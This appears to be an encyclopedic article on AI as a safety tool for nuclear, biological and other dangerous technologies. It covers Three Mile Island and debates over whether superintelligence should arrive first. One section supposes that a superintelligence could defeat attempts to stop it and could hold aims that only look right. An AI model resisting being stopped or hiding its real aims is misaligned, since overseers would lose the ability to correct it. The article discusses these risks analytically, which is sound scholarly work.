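# AI as a safety tool for other dangerous technologies

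## Which jobs AI might do in making a dangerous technology safe

AI as a safety tool is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent accidents and misuse of another technology that can do serious harm. Computers have helped to run reactors and fly aircraft for decades, mostly by following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems instead learn their behaviour from data, and their makers often cannot say exactly why a system gave a particular answer. The best-known type, the large language model, learns from a vast body of text and produces text, code and analysis on request. Whether people can rely on such systems to keep other technologies safe is an open question, and the answer depends largely on which job the AI does and who checks it.

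Nuclear reactors are the classic dangerous technology, and one that loses its cooling can melt its fuel and release radioactive material. An engineered organism that infects people could spread far beyond the laboratory that made it. Toxic chemicals can leak from a factory or be released on purpose. An aircraft can carry hundreds of people who cannot get out if it fails, and software is dangerous where lives depend on it, as in a hospital or a power grid. Molecular manufacturing, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology, does not exist yet. It would build objects by placing molecules one by one, and people who worry about it think it could make weapons as easily as anything else.

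### How engineers make such a technology safe

The US Defense Department's *System Safety* sets out the steps in order. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, apply those measures, verify the reduction, formally accept whatever risk remains, and manage it until the system is retired. Civilian industries follow roughly the same steps under other names, and most add an outside regulator.

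Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, comes near the start of safety work. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a summary of the Defense Department's standard, the search has to cover hardware, software and the interfaces between them, including those between people and the machine.

The next step is risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe each identified hazard is. Under the same standard, engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level and combine the two into a code. They prefer to use measured failure rates, and "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. When no such rates exist, as is usually the case with anything new, they use verbal descriptions instead. Under the standard, training, warning signs and protective equipment can't move a hazard into the lowest class, which is reserved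 for hazards that engineers have eliminated.

Estimating a risk is separate from deciding how much of it to accept. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the AI industry, traces the first formal frameworks for risk analysis to work that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr published in 1969. Starr held that risk analysis mixes questions that science can address with questions about what the public values and will accept. A better estimate, whether a person or a machine produces it, helps only with the scientific questions.

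Engineers then design the safeguards, and they do it in layers. Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards in layers, so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, works with five levels for a reactor. In its glossary the IAEA gives each level a purpose:

1. Prevent departures from normal operation, and prevent the failure of equipment that matters for safety.
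2. Detect and control any departure before it grows into an accident.
3. Stop an accident from damaging the reactor core, and bring the plant back to a safe state.
4. If the core is damaged anyway, keep the accident from progressing to a large or early release of radioactive material.
5. If a large release happens, limit the harm that the radiation does.

Defence in depth is meant to ensure that "no single technical, human or organizational failure could lead to harmful effects". That works only if the layers are independent, because a shared weakness can defeat several at once, and the IAEA treats independence as a necessary part of the idea. The agency also uses the term for security, where the layers are obstacles that an attacker would have to overcome. This use matters for organisms and chemicals because the danger there includes people who intend harm.

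Someone then has to convince a regulator with a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For nuclear facilities, the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* requires the organisation that runs the facility to carry out and document the safety assessment, have it independently verified, and submit it to the regulator as part of the licence application. Guerra and Khlaaf stress that licensing is not only about producing documents, but also exists so that people reason about the plant, explore the trade-offs between designs, and can explain why the plant is safe.

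After that, the plant runs, its staff monitor it, and people learn from what goes wrong. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of such experience, but molecular manufacturing has none, so anyone who wants to make it safe in advance has only analysis and simulation.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the most serious accident in the operating history of American commercial nuclear power, and its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident step by step.

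A reactor of this type has two water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat from the core, which holds the fuel, to the steam generators. There the heat boils water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drives a turbine. At about four in the morning, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The trouble probably began in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. This equipment had caused repeated problems over the previous 18 months, and nobody had taken effective steps to fix them. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. Because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

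The plant had emergency cooling water for such a loss, and the water was flowing. The staff did not know the true state of the reactor. The relief valve had stuck open a year earlier, so the plant had fitted an indicator light in the control room. But the light showed only that the valve had received a signal, and on the morning of the accident the staff thought the valve was closed. They also had no instrument to measure the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel is always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank at the top of the primary circuit, and the pressurizer looked full enough.

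The staff cut back the emergency water within minutes to keep it from filling the pressurizer completely. Later, the open valve lowered the pressure so far that the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, so the staff turned them off. Each step was reasonable given the readings they had, but together the steps uncovered the core, which overheated.

Better training might have interrupted the sequence of events. The water in the primary circuit had reached saturation, the boiling point for its pressure. The operators understood the concept in general terms, but nobody had trained them specifically in what saturation could do to the core. The company that ran the plant believed that saturation had occurred in an incident a year before, but it had not made the danger clear to the operators.

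The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people around the plant received on average only about 1 millirem of radiation above the normal background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. In the IAEA's terms, the measures against core damage failed, but the barriers against a large release held.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, had already estimated the probability of accidents of this type. The NRC's predecessor commissioned the study at a time when it wanted to restore public trust in nuclear power. As Guerra and Khlaaf recount, regulators had until then concentrated on design-basis accidents, those that a plant must be able to withstand. WASH-1400 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of whole sequences of failures, including unlikely ones. The analysts estimated three things: the chance that the core is damaged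 or melts, the chance that radiation then escapes from the containment (the gas-tight shell around the reactor), and the chance that people fall ill or die as a result. They ranked small losses of coolant, like the one a stuck-open relief valve causes, among the more probable ways for a core to melt.

The study's data on equipment reliability were uncertain, and it overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. Guerra and Khlaaf say that these gaps led the NRC to move away from the study in 1979. But its ranking of small coolant losses was sound, and had been public for more than three years before the accident.

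Correct analysis on paper does not by itself make a technology safe. Nobody took the practical steps needed to apply the study's ranking in the Pennsylvania control room, such as wiring the indicator light to the valve's actual position, measuring the water level in the vessel, and drilling the operators on saturation. A cleverer analyst would probably have changed little that morning. It would be a mistake to generalise too far from one accident, since a hazard that no analyst has listed gets no safeguard, and a study with fewer gaps might have persuaded more people to act on it. But anyone who expects AI to make a technology safe through better analysis has to explain how that analysis will reach the people and equipment that need it.

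Learning from the accident was slow as well. Workers first entered the reactor building in July 1980, removed the top of the reactor vessel in July 1984, and finished taking out the fuel in January 1990. Over the years the NRC demanded more reliable relief valves, better instruments and an overhaul of operator training. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and used risk assessment more to find each plant's weak points.

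### Four jobs for AI

The most obvious job is finding and ranking hazards. A language model can read design documents, maintenance logs and incident reports in bulk, and other models can score thousands of chemicals or genetic sequences for likely danger. If an engineer had been able to run Three Mile Island's records through such a system in 1978, it might have flagged the water purifiers, or a valve that had already stuck once. The errors that matter most in this job are omissions, which are hard to catch because an engineer can examine every hazard on a list and still not notice that one is missing.

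AI can also simulate and design. A detailed physical simulation of a reactor core or a wing can take a long time to run, so engineers train surrogate models, which quickly approximate the results of a simulation or experiment, and use them to try many more designs. Other AI systems propose designs, such as an enzyme or a less toxic solvent. The worry is that these systems will give precise-looking figures for conditions that no test has covered.

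AI could monitor and control a reactor or an aircraft while it is operating. An AI system can compare hundreds of sensor readings at once. At Three Mile Island, such a system might have inferred from the falling pressure that a relief valve was stuck open, even though the indicator light suggested it was closed. It could then have raised an alarm or shut off the leaking line itself. This job gives people less time than the others to notice the AI's mistakes.

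The remaining job is drafting and reviewing paperwork, including the safety case. Guerra and Khlaaf list Microsoft, the reactor maker Westinghouse and the Idaho National Laboratory among the organisations with plans to use AI on nuclear licensing documents. A regulator could also use a language model to review an applicant's submission. If the applicant and the regulator used the same model, it could miss the same problem in both drafting and review.

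### How far to rely on it

People can rely on AI to different degrees in any of these jobs. Suppose that an AI system at Three Mile Island had concluded that the valve was open. If the system only gives advice, it displays a message, and the operators still read their own instruments and decide what to do. If its work is checked, its conclusion leads to action only after independent confirmation, such as an engineer comparing it with another instrument. The check might be an experiment for a design, or formal verification for a computer program, which is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification. If its work is not checked, the system shuts off the line itself, and any errors it makes affect the plant directly.

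A safety role is a task whose failure can let an accident happen, whoever or whatever performs it. Whether an AI has one depends on how much people rely on it. If engineers compile a full hazard list and an AI then adds a few entries, the AI has no safety role, because the engineers' list is just as good if the AI misses something. Once the engineers stop compiling their own list, the AI does have a safety role, even if everyone still calls its output advice. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because people tend to check a system's answers less carefully after seeing it be right a hundred times. When the AI's work is checked, much of the safety role falls on the check, so safety depends largely on how good the check is.

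There are four main positions on using AI to make dangerous technologies safe. Some people would build advanced AI first, up to and including superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field), and use it to make later technologies such as molecular manufacturing safe. Others would build AI tools used mainly for protection before AI that adds to the dangers. A more cautious group would use AI in safety work only where people can check its output. The most cautious would not give AI a safety role yet, which is Guerra and Khlaaf's view of language models in nuclear licensing.

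## The case for building advanced AI before other dangerous technologies

People who argue for building advanced AI first expect several dangerous technologies to arrive eventually, and they would rather face AI before the others are possible. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

### Bostrom's argument and Yudkowsky's earlier version

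Bostrom argues that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later. Humanity will then have to face its risks in any case, but the order in which technologies arrive affects which other dangers it faces first. His example is molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that people could use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, it could reduce or remove that danger along with other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both technologies. Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would probably keep the total risk lowest.

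The argument depends on AI helping with nanotechnology more than nanotechnology helps with AI. In an e-mail discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that success with "Friendly AI", his term for AI with reliably benevolent aims, would make nanotechnology easier to handle, while success with nanotechnology would not help with AI. He expected it to do harm, because nanotechnology would provide computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, and anyone who owned one could produce an AI by brute force without understanding how to make it safe.

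He also saw no way to develop nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. He therefore wrote humanity's chance of survival as the product of three probabilities: that AI comes first, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI succeeds in making it friendly. The formula has no term for survival if nanotechnology comes first, so in effect he set that chance at zero.

Yudkowsky (2008) put the case more cautiously in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. All else equal, he still preferred Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, and he added a practical reason to think about the order in which technologies are developed. A single well-funded group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most of the people involved, and stopping it for good can take all of them.

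### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as nuclear war or a large asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. A step risk, such as that of first building a superintelligence, comes from a single transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses this distinction to analyze the effects of delaying superintelligence. Each year of delay adds to the total state risk, but waiting does not by itself increase step risk, and it gives people time to prepare. A superintelligence with good aims could end most state risks and help people through any dangerous steps that come later.

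How fast to go then depends partly on the size of the state risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware, which would bring AI sooner, was probably bad from a standpoint that counts future generations. Someone can consistently want AI to come before nanotechnology without wanting it as soon as possible, and can even want both to come later.

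The same notes record an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, and nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. Something must therefore stop nearly every star from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably some danger that arrives before AI, because a runaway superintelligence would also spread and be visible. On this reasoning, the other risks are larger than Bostrom thought, and the case for hurrying is stronger. But the obstacle may just as well lie behind us, for instance in the origin of life, and then nothing follows about our future. Even if the reasoning is sound, it gives no way to quantify the risk from biotechnology or nanotechnology in particular.

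### The argument as a comparison

The whole argument fits into one comparison of the chances of survival. Let *a* be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if people build it now, and *b* the same probability if they build it later, after the other technology. Let *n* be the probability that the other technology causes a catastrophe when there is no superintelligence to help. Let *e* be the share of *n* that a successful AI removes. If AI comes first, people must survive the AI and then whatever is left of the other risk. If the other technology comes first, they must survive all of that risk and then the AI. AI first is the better order when

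(1 − a)(1 − n(1 − e)) > (1 − n)(1 − b)

The numbers in both rows of this table are invented. They show how the comparison works, and nobody should read them as estimates.

| Invented case | a | b | n | e | Survival, AI first | Survival, other technology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting makes AI slightly safer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.874 |
| Waiting makes AI much safer | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.903 |

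The other technology is equally dangerous in both rows, and AI removes the same share of that danger. The better order changes because waiting lowers the AI risk by two percentage points in one row and by ten in the other. As a shortcut for small risks, building AI first is safer when a − b, the extra danger from hurrying, is less than n × e, the danger AI would remove. Here n × e is 0.045, so building AI first is safer when a − b is 0.02 but not when it is 0.10.

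Yudkowsky's position in 2001 is an extreme case of the same inequality. He put *n* close to 1, and he had reason to expect *b* to exceed *a*, because nanocomputers would let careless people build AI. If *b* is at least as high as *a*, hurrying adds no risk, so AI should come first as long as it helps at all. Someone can accept the inequality but reject his view of *b*, since a later generation might know far more about controlling AI.

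The comparison treats both technologies as certain to arrive, which is Bostrom's premise about superintelligence. If people could permanently decline to build superintelligence, *b* would be zero and their chance of survival would be 0.95, higher than with AI first in either row. The comparison also treats the two risks as independent, though a war fought with nanotechnology would probably leave the survivors in a worse position to build AI carefully.

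### McAleese's estimate

McAleese tried to quantify the argument, starting with the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over this century at about 10%, assuming people make a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or higher with no safety work at all. Researchers had done only a little safety work by 2022, so he chose 50%.

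He then guessed that alignment research, the work of giving AI the aims people want it to have, would remove about one percentage point of risk a year, which would mean the whole problem takes about 50 years to solve. On these numbers, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about 1% to the other existential risks.

McAleese used Ord's figures to estimate that state risks total about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times too small to favour hurrying, and concluded that people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much of this risk. Other step risks make a stronger case for hurrying. Ord's figures for this century are about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin and 1 in 50 for other such risks, which together come to about 8%, close to his figure for AI. But 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1% a year,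 well below the break-even. These risks would favour hurrying only if nearly all of the 8% fell within about eight years.

The break-even annual risk of other catastrophes is probably higher than 1%. When the AI risk is 50%, one more year of research raises the chance of surviving AI from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. A 2% chance of some other catastrophe during that year would cancel the gain. The break-even falls towards 1% only as the AI risk approaches zero.

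Nobody has measured any of these inputs. McAleese calls both the 50% and the one point a year very uncertain, and his assumption of steady progress is also a guess. He argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for comparing AI with asteroids, but too imprecise for comparing AI with engineered pandemics, since Ord's estimates for those two risks differ by a factor of three.

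McAleese preferred to reach advanced AI first by delaying other dangerous technologies rather than by speeding up AI. Speeding up AI leaves less time for alignment research, which he thought could cancel the benefit of developing AI first or even raise the total risk. Delaying the other technologies would preserve that time, but it requires a good deal of international cooperation, which he admitted might be hard to get.

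### What the AI would have to be like

The argument depends on the AI sharing our aims, as Bostrom said explicitly in 2003. He thought a superintelligence might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it, so its top goal had to be friendliness from the start. He also warned that its makers could build it to serve only themselves, or that a well-meaning team could make a mistake in its goals that nobody noticed in time.

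Bostrom thought that good aims would last, because an agent that wants one thing has a reason not to make itself want something else. But he limited this claim to systems with a definite, explicitly declared top goal. Systems that learn their behaviour from data have no such goal, so his reassurance doesn't obviously apply to them, and *a* has to include the chance that an AI's aims only look right.

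The argument also depends on *e* being large. In the invented case where waiting makes AI only slightly safer, building AI first is better only if AI removes more than about 42% of the other risk. Bostrom's superintelligence would easily exceed that threshold, since he found it hard to think of any problem it could not at least help to solve. But solving a problem is only part of preventing an accident. At Three Mile Island, the useful analysis already existed but never reached the control room. A superintelligence that only gave advice would do little about people who ignored the advice or wanted to cause harm. To stop a hostile group from making a weapon, it would have to watch laboratories, run defences or control supplies, and people would have to give it the power to do so. So *a* and *e* probably rise together. An AI with more control over other technologies can remove more of their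 risk, but people also lose more if its aims turn out to be wrong.

*Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, similarly argues that AI in general does not automatically solve the most important problems first and will not by default neutralise the new risks it creates. People would have to work for a large *e* by aiming AI at defence before they need that defence.

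Bostrom's own predictions raise another objection. He wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quickly develop almost any technology then foreseeable, including mature molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He also wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. So building AI first wouldn't delay nanotechnology, and may bring it forward by decades.

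If AI brings other dangerous technologies sooner, the harm depends on who controls the AI. A single friendly superintelligence could control how nanotechnology is developed, and getting nanotechnology early might then do no harm. If several states or companies own comparable systems that do what their owners ask, each could end up with weapons based on these technologies. The danger could also start well before superintelligence, when AI can help someone design a pathogen but cannot yet protect everyone else from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges that a sudden acceleration in AI would bring. Researchers can measure whether AI already helps attackers more than defenders, and some have begun to.

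The inequality can account for this with a larger *n* when AI comes first. In the case where waiting makes AI slightly safer, *n* could rise from 0.05 to almost 0.29 before building AI first lost its advantage, provided that AI still removed 90% of that risk. If AI removed only half, a rise to 0.06 would be enough to reverse the result. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI would only partly reduce other risks than if it would nearly eliminate them.

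### The 2026 debate on pace

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only the interests of people alive today and leaving future generations for later work. On this view, the main danger of waiting is death, mostly from ageing and disease, which he thinks superintelligent medicine could largely prevent. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

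His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability *x* still lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

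People could also wait for AI to become safer before launching it. The table shows the wait that maximises expected years of life in the basic model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The yearly reduction in risk is a percentage of the remaining risk.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
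| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These results depend on how people value the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years.

With McAleese's guesses, launching advanced AI immediately gives people a longer expected life than waiting a year in Bostrom's basic model. If AI risk is 50% and falls by one point a year, waiting a year adds 1% of 1,400 years, or 14 years, to a person's expected life, plus the year itself. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing an even chance at 1,400 years, which reduces expected life by 17.5 years. With the same inputs, McAleese thought a year's delay was easily worth the extra state risk, because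 he counted only catastrophes that end humanity's future. His approach and Bostrom's model differ in whose lives they count, and a better estimate of AI risk would not settle that difference.

An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), weighed the risk of launching AGI against the background risk to humanity. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, though this is a much lower tolerance than 97%. Binder also warned that it is rational for selfish actors who want to survive to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

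Bostrom summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until AI is capable enough, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest at that late stage, because researchers can study the actual system. In many settings of his model, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Under this plan, AI still comes before molecular manufacturing, and probably before most of biotechnology's worst possibilities.

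He accepts that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the means to make new bioweapons or raising the chance of a major war. He treats this as a reason to keep the pause short, since a more capable AI could help contain those dangers. This answers the objection that AI brings other dangers forward, but only if the finished system is safe and people can use it for protection.

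Reactions to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* were mixed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized it as a case for going ahead, with any slowdown coming near the end and carrying its own risks. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A reply in the paper's forum discussion defended the approach, arguing that concern for existing people may be one component of a more complex ethical view and that it helps to work out one component at a time. Bostrom points to his earlier work on the interests of future generations, in which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

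Yudkowsky has changed sides. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure that supports it. They now think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. That puts *a* near 1, which makes building AI first the worse choice for almost any value of the other risk. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically enhanced scientists. A ban that long would probably let biotechnology and nanotechnology arrive before AI, unless governments held those back as well.

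Others want a slower pace without going so far. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. He expects world-transforming AI in about a decade. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in two or three years. In an interview with Reed, recorded in June 2026, he said the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

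If Irving is right about the timing, superintelligence will probably arrive before molecular manufacturing even if governments slow it by several years. A delay of that length could lower the AI risk without changing the order. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's 2003 argument and still want AI to slow down, as long as AI still arrives first. The case for slowing AI is harder to make with engineered pathogens, which may be much closer.

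People who favour speed reply that a slowdown may not go as planned. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it brings would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to military programmes or less cooperative states. Hardware could keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A brief moratorium could become permanent. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, which is the argument from order again.

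Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so they cannot be weighed directly against the safety gained from a pause. He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

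## The case for building protective AI tools first

Some people want to use AI for protection long before anyone builds a superintelligence. They would speed up the development of particular tools, such as a system that spots new viruses or one that checks whether a country is keeping a treaty, so that each is ready before the danger it guards against. If they succeed, they lower *n*, the risk from the other technology, without anyone taking on *a*, the risk from superintelligence.

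### From Bostrom to Buterin

Bostrom named the underlying idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that if a technology is profitable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody will evade a ban on it. Some evasion may be tolerable for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild. People have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. Bostrom therefore wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many states could attack with it, and research on vaccines, sensors and protective gear to run ahead of biological weapons.

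He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, and he argued for this again in 2003. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would include it today. He wonders whether people's examples of such technologies simply depend on which danger they are discussing at the time.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, shifted attention from single inventions to portfolios of technologies, and proposed that governments and other funders look for chances to change the relative timing of those technologies. Their co-author Anders Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of technologies worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. Defensive technologies limit the harm without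 changing its source, as seat belts do in a car. Substitutes do the same job with less risk.

Solar power is his best example of a substitute that people deliberately sped up. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of its original level. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break is a purer example, because the danger has not arrived yet. Powerful quantum computers would break nearly all of today's encryption, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to replace it before such computers exist.

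Yudkowsky points out that one well-funded group can speed up a technology. As Sandberg brings out, this also means that a good project can still go ahead when most funders misjudge it. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising that a project is worth funding, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of them will. But the same arithmetic applies to a harmful project that each funder has a 20% chance of mistaking for a good one.

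Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, brought these ideas to a wider public with *My techno-optimism* (2023), a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but he denied that the pursuit of profit alone would steer it in safe directions. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate drew engineers and money to the work. In both cases people were responding to damage they could already see and survive, so neither shows that people can build protection before the damage occurs, as a fast-spreading engineered virus would require.

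Buterin calls his programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he asks for protection that doesn't depend on good people, or good AIs, being in charge. Bostrom's friendly superintelligence, by contrast, would protect everyone centrally. Buterin prefers measures such as filtered indoor air and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.

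The criticism Buterin found most persuasive was that if AI reaches human level in three years and superintelligence three years after that, nobody can build all these protections in time, so somebody must also slow the dangerous work. He largely accepted this. He would start by making people who use AI, and perhaps the companies that supply it, legally liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an authorization every week.

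### The Forethought proposal

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose another response to the shortage of time, which is to prepare in advance so that each protective tool comes into use as soon as the underlying models are good enough. They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but expect it to make protective tools much easier to build.

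They sort the most promising tools into three clusters, which correspond to seeing a danger, agreeing what to do about it, and doing it:

- **Epistemic tools** help people to understand what is coming. An AI forecaster with a strong record could warn of a new technology before it arrives, and rival governments might trust it enough to plan around the same forecast.
- **Coordination tools** help groups to reach and keep agreements. An AI arms inspector could examine a site and report whether a state is keeping a treaty, without leaking anything else it had seen.
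- **Risk-targeted tools** work on one danger. AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop someone making a pandemic virus, or detect a dangerous virus while it is still possible to contain it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then list ways to speed up the development of such a tool. One is to collect data, because AI systems learn a task better from good examples of it. Somebody could gather working notes and conversations as well as finished research, or record identified mistakes to train a system that helps people avoid them. Another is to create a test that scores performance on the task, because developers can train systems to do better on it.

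Another way is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored information and a sequence of steps to follow. Good scaffolding gets more out of an existing model. The next model may make it unnecessary, but building it can still be worthwhile if it helps at a critical moment or produces data for later systems.

Another recommendation is to secure computing power early. Once AI systems do much of the research, the speed of work on a problem will depend heavily on how much computing power it gets. Company leaders and governments decide that, so people who want pandemic defences should persuade them in advance. Some barriers unrelated to AI also need removing. For example, a health agency may refuse a tool that it doesn't trust or that exposes patients' data.

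Even a lead of months could matter. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to help someone design a pathogen arrives in month 24, and a monitor able to catch that pathogen arrives in month 27. Finishing the monitor four months sooner turns a three-month gap into a one-month lead. If the monitor would otherwise have arrived in month 36, the same effort leaves a gap of eight months instead of twelve, which still helps with a state risk like this one.

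Fast progress also makes delay more harmful. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, a tool built on six-month-old models would handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models could. A tool that would have been adequate a year ago might then be useless against current threats.

### Whether hurrying a tool makes a difference

An obvious objection is that companies will build useful tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly agree. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, and they think fashionable or profitable tools may arrive only weeks or months sooner. They expect larger gains, perhaps many months or even years, for tools that are hard to envision or have a weak market. These ranges are judgements, and the two give no measured example of a tool that was deliberately sped up. Deliberate support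 did change the course of solar power, but that support lasted for decades.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) takes the objection further. Money spent on a tool may displace money that investors would have spent, in which case the tool returns to its old schedule once the support ends. Better AI may also make the whole effort easy to copy a little later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market could take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it covers the dangerous period. They advise supporters to choose tools that the market neglects.

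A drawback of this advice is that neglected tools may lack users, since the market often neglects a tool because few people will pay for it. Companies would gladly buy better sales forecasts, but a detector for a virus that may never appear has no such customer, so governments would probably have to pay for it and keep it running. Supporters can do the most good with neglected tools, but besides inventing them, they also have to find people to pay for them and use them.

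A protective tool could also become obsolete before anyone uses it. Older translation software lost its value when deep learning arrived, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the same to happen to some of these tools. They therefore favour short projects and good datasets, which should remain useful when the models change, over scaffolding built for one model.

Some critics worry that work on any AI application speeds up AI as a whole and shortens the time left to make it safe. How serious this concern is depends on the tool. Automated negotiation is far from the centre of AI research, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect its effect on the general pace to be very small. Building it may attract investment to AI, but may also draw talented people away from more central work. Automating research in one field could spill over into others, and for tools of this kind they would weigh the benefit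 of having the tool sooner against the preparation that people would lose.

They still prefer speeding up protective technology to slowing down dangerous technology. Almost everyone welcomes a good safety tool, whereas trying to stop a technology makes enemies, and another developer can build it instead. Nielsen thinks this argument, which goes back to Bostrom, gives bans too little credit, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having. He finds it plausible that opposition to nuclear power kept some types of nuclear technology from being developed, mostly by raising their cost. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, none worked completely, but bans worked better when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it. On that pattern, a ban might hold back a new kind of reactor for a long time but would do much less to hold back software.

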